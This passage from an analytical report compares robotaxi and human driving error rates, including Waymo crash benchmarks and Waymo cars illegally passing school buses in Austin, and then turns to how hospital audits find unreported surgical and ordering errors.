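|---|---|---|
| Ride-hail study | Ride-hail drivers, San Francisco streets | 64.9 |
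| 100-Car Study | Volunteers, everyday driving | about 41 |
| SHRP 2 | Volunteers at six locations, all road types | 20.2 |
| Police reports, corrected for under-recording | Passenger vehicles, San Francisco surface streets | 10.49 |
| Police reports, corrected for under-recording | Passenger vehicles, US surface streets | 9.40 |
| Police reports as filed | Passenger vehicles, San Francisco surface streets | 5.86 |
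| Police reports as filed | Passenger vehicles, US surface streets | 4.10 |

The ride-hail rate is 11 times the police-reported rate for San Francisco, and the SHRP 2 rate is about five times the national one. These ratios overstate or understate police under-recording by an unknown amount, because the rates cover different driving and different kinds of crash. The San Francisco comparison is between ride-hail drivers and all drivers of passenger vehicles in the county, and SHRP 2 includes motorways while the police figures don't. The recordings also include contacts too slight for anyone to report.

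NHTSA made a more direct estimate by combining police data, insurance claims and a national telephone survey. It estimated that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries never enter police records. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, suggests that drivers may be avoiding higher insurance premiums. Many crashes also fall below the damage threshold for a report, which is $1,000 in California.

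Correcting the San Francisco police figures in this way raises the rate from 5.86 to 10.49, which is still less than a sixth of the ride-hail rate. Part of the remaining gap must be contacts that people would not mention even in a survey. The correction is also uncertain, because Waymo's safety data page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, citing the same NHTSA report both times. The first figure means multiplying the police count by 2.5, and the second by 3.3. The page's two figures for injury crashes, 32% and 31.9%, agree, so comparisons based on injuries are more reliable than comparisons of all crashes.

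### What the recordings miss

An algorithm that looks for hard braking or swerving will miss some errors, such as a driver rolling through a red light at a steady speed with no other car around. Researchers can still search the recordings for a particular situation. Ali and colleagues used turning motion, GPS and digital maps to find more than 2.1 million turns at intersections in the SHRP 2 data. This directly counts the opportunities to make an error while turning, but the errors themselves are harder to find when they leave no trace in the sensor data. The random sample of 32,000 ordinary moments could include such errors, but only if they are common. An error that appears in none of those moments could still occur as often as once in about 10,700 moments.

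Volunteers also know about the cameras, though Dingus and colleagues still recorded severe drowsiness, impairment, aggressive driving and traffic violations. The researchers checked whether behaviour changed over the year, as it might if drivers gradually forgot about the equipment. The relative risk of an event fell strongly across one set of weeks they compared, but rose and then fell across another, so the size of any camera effect is unclear. People who would refuse to take part may also drive differently from those who agree.

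The equipment misses some crashes too, as the ride-hail study showed when its two methods disagreed about minor ones.

For rare errors, however, the main limitation is the number of miles. If analysts searched all 34.5 million miles of SHRP 2, the largest naturalistic driving study in the world, and found no case of some error, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the human rate of about 0.09 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would make the error about 24 times in 271.3 million miles, the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. A robotaxi fleet could therefore make the error 20 times over that distance and still not be demonstrably worse than people. The bound is weaker still if a few drivers account for most of the errors, because the study had only about 3,500 participants.

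Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) draw a similar conclusion about severe crashes in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. Recordings capture frequent, minor contacts well, but millions of miles are too few to measure deaths or serious injuries. Researchers use police data for severe outcomes, despite the under-recording, because those data cover billions or trillions of miles.

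### Matching people with robotaxis

Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, explain how to turn police reports into a suitable baseline for robotaxis. The first step is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash with two crashed vehicles, and a company calculates its crash rate by counting each of its own vehicles that crashes. Cruise cites US totals for 2021 of 13.2 million crashes and 23.6 million vehicles involved. With these totals, dividing crashes by vehicle miles understates the human rate by about 44%. Scanlon and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier studies comparing police data with automated vehicles had made this mistake.

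Human and AI crash rates also have to come from the same place to be comparable. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found 2.4 injury-causing crashes per million motorway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. Rates also vary within a city, so Waymo reweights its baselines towards the districts where its cars drive most. Road and vehicle types have to match too, so the baselines for Waymo's early service leave out motorways, buses and heavy lorries. Nobody has managed to match weather, traffic density and time of day, mostly because mileage data don't include them.

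Finally, the human and automated crash counts must cover crashes of the same severity. NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Until an amendment in June 2025, it covered even trivial contacts. Comparing those reports with police records of human crashes would make almost any robotaxi look dangerous. Kusano and colleagues instead compared Waymo with human drivers separately on injury crashes and on police-reported crashes. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, its rate was 80% lower than the human rate for injury crashes and 55% lower for police-reported crashes.

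The results for crashes of all severities combined were more mixed. Waymo did significantly better in three comparisons, and another three showed no significant difference. Kusano and colleagues then excluded collisions in which both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph, which were about half of Waymo's collisions. After that, Waymo did significantly better in all but one comparison. The result for all crashes therefore depended largely on whether the lightest collisions were counted.

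There is no usable human baseline for those contacts. Waymo says on its data page that comparable human rates for speed changes under 1 mph cannot currently be estimated with high certainty. Such contacts make up 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The company's sensors detect touches that a human driver might not feel. No one knows whether people have more or fewer of these contacts than Waymo's cars, although such contacts are probably the most common type of crash.

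### How robotaxis compare on crashes that people would report

In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to match severity by removing the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding an estimate of unreported human crashes. They reduced 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 after excluding private property, manual driving and events that were not really crashes. They read the company's account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person driving an ordinary car would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 incidents (22%).

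Only Waymo published its mileage, so the comparison of rates covers Waymo alone. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The results depend on the researchers' judgment of what a reasonable person would report, which is a weakness. To check their coding, they looked at whether the federal records mentioned police involvement. The records did for 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of those coded no. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that they overcounted reportable robotaxi crashes, if anything. That seems to conflict with their own percentages, which imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 the researchers counted.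 But only a very large error would change the conclusion. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to misjudge nearly half of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents that they set aside.

The choice of area matters more. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The human figure for San Francisco, 2.40 per million miles, covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars didn't drive. Kusano and colleagues use a figure of 5.86 for San Francisco County, and Waymo's rate would be about 73% lower than that. The two human figures cover different years and vehicles, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 35% understates the difference on the streets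 where Waymo operated.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, but this comparison favours the robotaxi for a reason unrelated to driving skill. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but accept that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit to the public.

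In its latest totals, covering 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than expected at the human baseline rate, 82% fewer with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. About three crashes involved serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The human rate for crashes with any injury includes the 32% correction for under-recording. Without the correction, it would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the crash reports are public, and the IIHS researchers reached a similar result for reportable crashes by a different method.

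These rates count every crash a vehicle was in, whoever caused it, so they don't measure errors. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit the line of stopped cars and killed a person in one of them, and that car bumped the Waymo. A report circulating in New York claims that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hail drivers, and this crash makes up a third of its statistical case.

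Teoh and colleagues came closer to measuring an error rate by looking at who hit whom. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead twice, and other drivers ran into them 13 times. Per mile, Waymo's rate of hitting the car ahead was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Some other kinds of crash were too few for a useful comparison. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, so its rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly four times the human rate.

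### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) instead compares the kinds of crashes that robotaxis and people have, which requires no mileage. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' accounts of their crashes into the categories of NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison with people covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, and most of the results concern the driverless ones.

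Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. The share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate, because the share of one type also falls when other types become more common. But Waymo's mileage-based figures show a similar pattern. The company reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human baseline, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

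Other differences shrank or disappeared on closer inspection. When Jang counted every crash after which a vehicle needed towing, backing crashes looked ten times as common among robotaxis as among people. But companies tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only crashes after which the other vehicle was towed, no backing crashes remained. Empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injuries.

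For rear-end crashes, Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which substitutes a count of innocent parties for the missing mileage. Drivers can do little to stop someone from running into them from behind, so the number of times this happens to a group should be roughly proportional to how much the group drives. Dividing the group's rear-end collisions with cars ahead by that number gives a striking ratio:

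striking ratio = (times the group hits the car ahead) / (times another vehicle hits the group from behind)

Automated vehicles hit the car ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The human ratio was 1.000, and it would be the same however well people drove, because each rear-end crash between two human drivers adds one to both counts. It is an average over all drivers, and a group of careful drivers would have a lower ratio. Excluding the largest operator gave a similar ratio of 0.143 for automated vehicles, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

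The method fails if robotaxis provoke rear-end collisions, for example by braking abruptly, because they would then be hit more often than their mileage warrants and the ratio would make them look better than they are. Jang replies that the robotaxis in these crashes were stationary no more often than human-driven cars were, but this is weak reassurance because a car can brake abruptly without stopping. The mileage data from Teoh and colleagues provide a better test, at least for Waymo. If Waymo's cars provoked such collisions, other drivers should hit them more often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, but the estimate is 40% less often. Waymo's cars hit the car ahead in 2 crashes and were hit from behind in 13, a ratio of 0.15, while per mile they hit the car ahead at only 0.09 times the human rate. In this case, the method seems to have made the robotaxi look slightly worse than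 it was.

Jang's results also depend on who writes the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the language model labeled it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the companies' wording, and based the striking ratio on the contact data instead. Quasi-induced exposure can make up for missing mileage data, but it still requires a recorded collision between someone who made the error and someone who did not, so it can't be used for errors that end without a collision.

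## Do people pass stopped school buses less often than robotaxis do?

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and wait until the signals turn off. Crash records rarely show violations, but cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, record them. Between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026, the cameras caught about 8,000 vehicles passing illegally, 25 of which were Waymo robotaxis. Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than people do, while a prominent critic says they may do ten times worse.

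### The Austin and Atlanta violations

The Austin cameras are part of an enforcement programme the city authorised in 2015. Jim Harris writes in School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* that every bus in the district carries them, and that police issue a $300 citation after confirming a violation on video.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blamed a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of its cars received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

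On 22 September a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. A news report about it led NHTSA to open an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school district to review its own footage. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found 20 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, none of which its bus drivers had reported.

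Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that they knew of 19 violations, five of them after that assurance. They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo refused, but announced a recall in early December, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. Waymo had finished installing the corrected software in all 3,067 recalled vehicles on 17 November.

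In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, doubts Waymo's explanation. Koopman points out that in many of the videos the car neither stopped nor visibly slowed, so it can't have stopped properly and then set off too early. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations Austin had found by 20 November.

The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations, opened its own inquiry. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

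On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the fix to 2,895 Waymo vehicles was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is confidential. In Austin's public figures, only a minority of violations came after the fix. The district knew of 16 by 18 November and 25 by February, so at most about nine were later. Unless NHTSA left out many early cases, its majority must include incidents from other places or later months. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation, and few cities are known to have cameras on every bus.

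### How common the error is among people

In the incident that investigators have described most fully, human drivers and a robotaxi passed the same stopped school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the bus stopped on an undivided Austin street to pick up children shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

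The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, as did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed in total, only one of them a robotaxi. The Waymo had stopped correctly and moved off after the agent gave it the wrong answer, so Waymo's violations reflect the performance of both its software and its remote staff.

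The usual national figure comes from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, which decided in 2010 to start a yearly survey, according to NASDPTS's *National Stop Arm Violation Count*. Bus drivers who volunteer count the vehicles that illegally pass them on a single day. In 2025 more than 114,000 drivers counted 67,258 passes, as Bus & Motorcoach News' *Survey reveals widespread illegal passing of school buses nationwide* reports. They made up 31% of the country's school bus drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *2025 NASDPTS Survey Reports Illegal Passing Stats* (2025). Scaling up to all drivers and a school year of 180 days gives

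67,258 × 180 / 0.31 ≈ 39 million

which agrees with the published estimate of just under 40 million passes a year. The estimate for 2023–24 was higher, at 45.2 million, according to School Transportation News' *Troubling Trend of Illegal School Bus Passing Continues, National Survey Reports*. The 2026 estimate is 38.4 million, as School Bus Fleet (2026) reports.

These totals assume that one day represents the whole year and that the volunteers' routes are typical. The drivers also have to count while watching children get on and off, and cameras may catch far more violations. School Transportation News' *Red Means Go?* reports that nine buses with cameras in a trial in Visalia, California, recorded 3.1 violations per bus per day. The 2025 survey found about 0.6 per driver. But the trial's figures come from a press release about a camera company's product, and according to the release, the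 rate was one of the highest in the company's trials.

Illegal passes count as the same error type whatever the driver's reason. Some drivers don't know the law. *Reducing Illegal Passing of Stopped School Buses* (Wright, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in two Pennsylvania cities and found that about 17% did not know they must stop and stay stopped when they come up behind a bus on a two-lane road. Respondents also had poor knowledge of the rule for approaching a bus from the front on an undivided four-lane road, which is close to the Waymo's situation on 12 January. Other drivers know the law and ignore it. Harris cites an NHTSA study in which over 30% of violations happened because drivers didn't care and another 25% because they were in a hurry.

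### Violations per vehicle

Waymo's 25 violations are about 0.3% of Austin's 8,000. Koopman quotes an assistant police chief for the school district, who acknowledged that such a share seems like "a small drop in the bucket". How Waymo compares with other drivers depends on how much of the traffic around stopped buses is Waymos. If they accounted for one in every 320 encounters with a stopped bus, they would be passing buses at the same rate as everyone else.

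Koopman and Harris both try to allow for this by dividing violations by the number of vehicles. Koopman divides 24 violations by a fleet of 200 cars to get 12%, and puts the human figure at about 1%, or 7,000 violations among 700,000 residents. Harris assumes just over 100 Waymos and 2.1 million other vehicles in greater Austin. On those numbers, one Waymo in four passed a bus, compared with one ordinary vehicle in 263, which Harris reports as a 65-fold difference. The table applies every combination of their assumptions to the same 25 Waymo violations and 8,000 violations by other vehicles.

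| Waymo cars in Austin | Human drivers or vehicles | Violations per Waymo | Violations per human driver or vehicle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 700,000 | 12.5% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 700,000 | 25% | 1.1% | 22 |
| 200 | 2.1 million | 12.5% | 0.4% | 33 |
| 100 | 2.1 million | 25% | 0.4% | 66 |

The sixfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about how many Waymos were in Austin and which people to compare them with. Many vehicles in Greater Austin never go near one of the district's buses, so dividing by every vehicle in the area makes people look more careful than they are.

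A larger problem is that a robotaxi drives much further than a private car. NHTSA's figures of about 2,000 Waymo cars and two million miles a week work out to 1,000 miles per car each week. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, or 13,000 a year, each Waymo drives four times as far. Dividing the ratios in the table by four gives a range of about 3 to 16.

Waymos and private cars may also meet different numbers of stopped school buses per mile. Waymos drive mostly on city streets, which may raise their number of encounters. But they also work at midday and late at night, when few school buses are running, while many parents and commuters drive at the hours when children are travelling. If Waymos met about three times as many stopped buses per mile as private cars did, the elevenfold gap that follows from Koopman's assumptions would disappear. Closing Harris's gap would take a factor of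 16, which is harder to believe.

### Repeat offenders

Koopman also argues that people learn from being caught and are "more trainable" than Waymo's cars. About 98% of the drivers cited in Austin in the first semester did not get another citation, whereas Waymo's cars kept committing violations. But most people would not get another citation even if the fine had no effect on them. If all 700,000 residents were equally likely to commit each of the 7,000 violations, only about 0.5% of those caught once would be caught again in the same semester, less than the 2% who actually were.

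Some people drive past school buses every day and others never do, so the repeat rate expected by chance should be higher than 0.5%. If only 100,000 residents regularly met a bus, about 3.5% of those caught would be caught again by chance, and a repeat rate of 2% would suggest that the fine had deterred some drivers. Without knowing how often people meet buses, we can't tell whether the fines changed their behaviour.

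The comparison also changes what counts as a driver. The per-vehicle figures treat each Waymo as a separate motorist, but the argument about repeat offending treats the whole fleet as one. Assuming 200 cars, the fleet drives about 200,000 miles a week in Austin, as much as 800 private cars. At the average rate, 800 residents would have had about nine violations in total by February. The fleet's 25 is still more, but the gap is much smaller than the one between a habitual offender and a driver who offends once.

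Shared software also means that one faulty release can introduce an error into every car within weeks, and one good fix should remove it from all of them. The violations after 17 November are therefore strong evidence that Waymo had not solved the problem when it said it had, but much weaker evidence that its cars pass stopped school buses more often than people do.

### Violations per meeting with a bus

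Comparing people with Waymos requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus for each, on the same routes and at the same times of day. No published study appears to give this rate for people. The camera data of Wright and colleagues, for example, measure violations per bus per day. *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease Still Too Many*, an article in School Transportation News, describes a talk by the psychologist Michael Hout, who has called for data that include legal stops, routes and times of day.

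NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to calculate how often its robotaxis pass one. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have published the answer. According to Waymo's recall report, its Safety Board had reviewed information about how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but the report gives no rates.

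Education Week (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, which allows a rough estimate of their violation rate. If "thousands" means 3,000, each of Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars meets about one school bus a week. At that rate, 200 cars in Austin would have had 4,400 encounters over some 22 school weeks, and 25 violations would be one in every 176 encounters. With 100 cars, the rate would be one in 88. With 200 cars and 9,000 weekly encounters across the fleet, it would be one in 528.

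The nearest starting point for a human rate is a one-day count in April 2024, when Texas bus drivers reported an average of 1.3 illegal passes each, according to TexEdNews' *Survey*. If a bus makes 40 stops a day and meets two vehicles at each stop, people would pass illegally about once in 62 encounters. With five vehicles at each stop, they would do so about once in 154. The numbers of stops and vehicles are guesses, and bus drivers probably miss some violations that cameras would catch.

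On these assumptions, Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses anywhere from one-eighth as often as people do to nearly twice as often. The range would be wider if many of Waymo's "encounters" were with buses that didn't have their stop arms out. If only one in ten had them out, Waymo's violation rate would be ten times higher, and Koopman's estimate of "perhaps 10x worse" could be right. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish either claim. Waymo has less excuse for the gap, since it presumably has logs of how often its cars met a stopped bus and what they did.

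Waymo said, in a statement Harris quotes from Reuters, that its "safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers". The company may have meant collisions, and none occurred in these incidents. But Austin and Atlanta together have recorded only 31 violations by Waymo cars, and by the rule of three, 31 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of almost 10% per pass. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes does not settle the question either, because it covers other situations and errors.

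### How to measure it

Three kinds of record could together supply the missing rates. The bus can log when and where it puts out its stop arm, and its cameras can show who passes. Traffic counts can then give a rough number of vehicles that met it:

vehicles meeting the bus ≈ vehicles per minute × minutes with the stop arm out

On a road with ten vehicles a minute, about five will encounter a bus that stops for half a minute. Some of those will be stuck behind a car that has already stopped, so their drivers could not pass the bus. An analyst would need video to tell these drivers from those who could pass, and would have to leave out vehicles on the far side of a divided road wherever the law does not require them to stop. The camera company would have to keep footage of drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't.

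Waymo's logs could provide the same information for its cars, including the times they waited correctly. Matching the logs to the buses' records by time and place would show whether either source had missed violations. The same reviewers should then judge the footage of human drivers and robotaxis by the same standard. This matters in Austin because the school district went back through its footage specifically to look for Waymos.

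Citations would be a poor substitute for reviewed footage. In the Pennsylvania cities, appeals overwhelmed the courts, judges dismissed cases, and some police departments stopped certifying violations consistently. Citations fell steeply, but the number of violations the camera company flagged did not fall during the publicity campaign. The company gave Wright and colleagues only combined totals, so they could not check how many flagged events were false positives.

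The part of this study that measures human drivers would be small. If people illegally pass a stopped school bus in one of every 100 encounters, 10,000 encounters would include about 100 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% if the violations were independent. Ten buses that each made 40 stops a day, with five vehicles at each stop, would produce that many encounters in one school week.

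## How do clinical audits find errors that were never reported?

Surgeons sometimes operate on the wrong part of the body or leave an instrument inside a patient. Patient-safety specialists call such errors "never events" because they should never happen, and researchers have published rates for them. Most of those rates are based on errors that somebody reported or sued over. Auditors can also find unreported errors, because hospital staff document most of what they do for each patient, and hospital software logs the orders they place and cancel.

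### Surgery on the wrong site

Kwaan, Studdert and Zinner (2006), in *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery*, estimated that surgeons operate on the wrong site once in 112,994 operations. They searched a large malpractice insurer's files from 1985 to 2004, which covered nearly three million operations. According to AHRQ (2006), the US agency that supported the study, the files held 1,153 malpractice claims and 259 other reports of losses related to surgery, and 40 of these involved wrong-site surgery. The published rate counts only 25 of the 40 because it excludes operations on the wrong part of the spine. Counting all 40 would give a rate of about one in 71,000.

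An error enters an insurer's files only if the patient makes a claim or the hospital reports it. If a surgeon cuts into the wrong knee, notices, closes the wound and apologises, the error may never appear there. AHRQ's summary therefore limits the estimate to errors serious enough to cause a lawsuit or a report to risk managers. A large hospital would see one such error every five to ten years.

*Wrong-site surgery, retained surgical items, and surgical fires* (Hempel, Maggard-Gibbons and Nguyen, 2015) reviews studies published after US hospitals adopted a standard checking procedure in 2004. The median rates were about one wrong-site operation per 100,000 procedures and one retained item, such as a sponge or clamp, per 10,000. According to The Hospitalist, the review estimates that about 500 wrong-site operations and 5,000 retained items occur in the United States each year.

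The individual estimates vary far more than these medians suggest, partly because each source of data captures different cases. *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* cites rates of wrong-site surgery from about one in 111,000 procedures to one in 2,200. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* describes a survey in which 25% of 138 neurosurgeons admitted having cut into the wrong side of a patient's head during their careers. At a rate of one in 112,994, a surgeon would need to perform about 32,500 operations, or 200 a year for more than 160 years, to have a 25% chance of doing this at least once. The neurosurgeons who answered may not have been typical. Some of their errors were probably incisions that they noticed and closed, which an insurer would not hear about.

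Definitions of wrong-site events also differ. The same article reports that Pennsylvania hospitals recorded 427 events over 30 months, of which 56% were near misses, so including near misses more than doubles the count. The denominator matters too. A surgeon can operate on the wrong knee but not on the wrong appendix, so a rate across all operations understates the risk in those where a mix-up is possible.

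Reports and payments can't establish how common these errors are. Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, note that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received 119 reports of retained objects in 2024. That is about 2% of the 5,000 a year that the review estimated. Bettis and colleagues also found that malpractice payment reports for never events fell by an average of 4.1% a year between 2004 and 2025. They warn against treating this as a fall in the error rate, because the data include only cases that ended in a payment, and one incident can produce several reports. The rate of one in 112,994 is best treated as a minimum.

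### Reports, charts and triggers

Hospitals most often track harm through voluntary reports from their staff. In chart review, trained reviewers instead read patients' records after discharge. This finds much more harm, but reading whole records is slow.

A trigger tool shortens the review by giving nurses or pharmacists a set list of signs of possible harm to look for in each record. These signs, called triggers, include an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug and a dose of an antidote. A trigger does not prove that anyone made an error, so the reviewer looks for its cause. If a patient received an opioid antidote, for example, the reviewer checks whether it was needed because of an overdose in hospital. A physician then confirms or rejects the finding.

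In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues compared three methods of detecting adverse events on the same 795 patients, who had stayed at three large US hospitals in October 2004. At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team also reviewed all the available records in full, as a standard for judging the methods.

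| Method | Harmful events found, out of 393 | Share of harmed patients identified at the hospital with full review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

The hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so unusual neglect probably does not explain the poor result for voluntary reports. None of the four reports concerned any of the eight fatal events, so staff were not reporting only the worst cases.

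The trigger tool's score of 94.9% is less impressive than it looks. The institute that developed the tool helped to fund the study, and all the authors had ties to it. The full review that served as the standard also relied on written records, so the score measures how well the tool finds documented harm. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who watch care directly find more harm. Still, these weaknesses could hardly explain the difference between 354 events and four.

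These counts measure harm, which can occur without an error, as when a patient reacts badly to a correctly prescribed drug. Classen and colleagues found harm in 33.2% of admissions but did not judge how much of it was preventable. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) used triggers and record review to assess both harm and preventability in a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. At least one harmful event occurred in 23.6% of admissions, but physicians judged only 222 of the 978 events preventable. Preventable events occurred in 6.8% of admissions. This figure is closer to an error rate than the 23.6%, but it still omits every error that did no harm, such as a wrong dose that didn't hurt the patient.

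In a more recent federal audit, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether their own systems had captured harm events found in an earlier review of Medicare patients' records. Daily Briefing's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the earlier review found 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. The inspector general asked about 266 of those events. The hospitals' systems had missed 49% of the 266, and for another 16% the answer was unclear.

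TechTarget contrasts this with an inspector general's report from 2012, which found that hospitals had missed 86% of events. Hospitals may have improved, but staff reporting may not have improved as much. According to OR Manager (2025), manual record review was the most common way hospitals detected the events they captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that government rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 captured events to outside authorities, but that they had reported only five.

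### Orders for the wrong patient

Suppose a doctor orders a scan for the wrong patient, notices the mistake a minute later, cancels the order and places it for the right patient. No harm follows, so the doctor probably doesn't file a report, and a reviewer who reads either patient's chart may see nothing unusual. But the hospital's ordering software has logged the first order, the cancellation and the second order.

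Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, used this sequence to count such errors automatically. Their measure is known as retract-and-reorder. National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet*, from a US organisation that endorses measures of healthcare quality, gives the rule. The software counts an event when

- a clinician places an order for one patient,
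- the same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes, and
- the same clinician places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

Dividing these events by all the electronic orders in the same period gives a rate.

A clinician might follow this sequence without having placed an order for the wrong patient. To find out how often this happens, researchers contacted clinicians within hours and asked what had happened. The interviews confirmed 170 of 223 events as wrong-patient orders, or 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe a false alarm in which a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to place the same order for someone else. In their validation studies, interviewers ask open questions instead of asking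 clinicians to admit an error. Two clinicians then classify each event independently and treat any event they are unsure about as a false alarm.

Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. The National Quality Forum puts this at 58 per 100,000 orders, and says one clinician in six placed such an order that year and one inpatient in 37 was the subject of one. It also cites 2003 data in which 120 institutions voluntarily reported an average of nine wrong-patient orders each over seven months. That is about 15 a year per institution, compared with an average of about 1,300 at the four hospitals. The hospitals may have differed in size, and the 2003 reports covered only medication errors, but a difference this large suggests that staff reported very few wrong-patient orders.

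The interviews also changed researchers' explanation for the error. Spector and colleagues report that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the confirmed errors. Clicking on the name next to the right one in a list, which researchers had blamed after earlier surveys and focus groups, accounted for only 10.6%.

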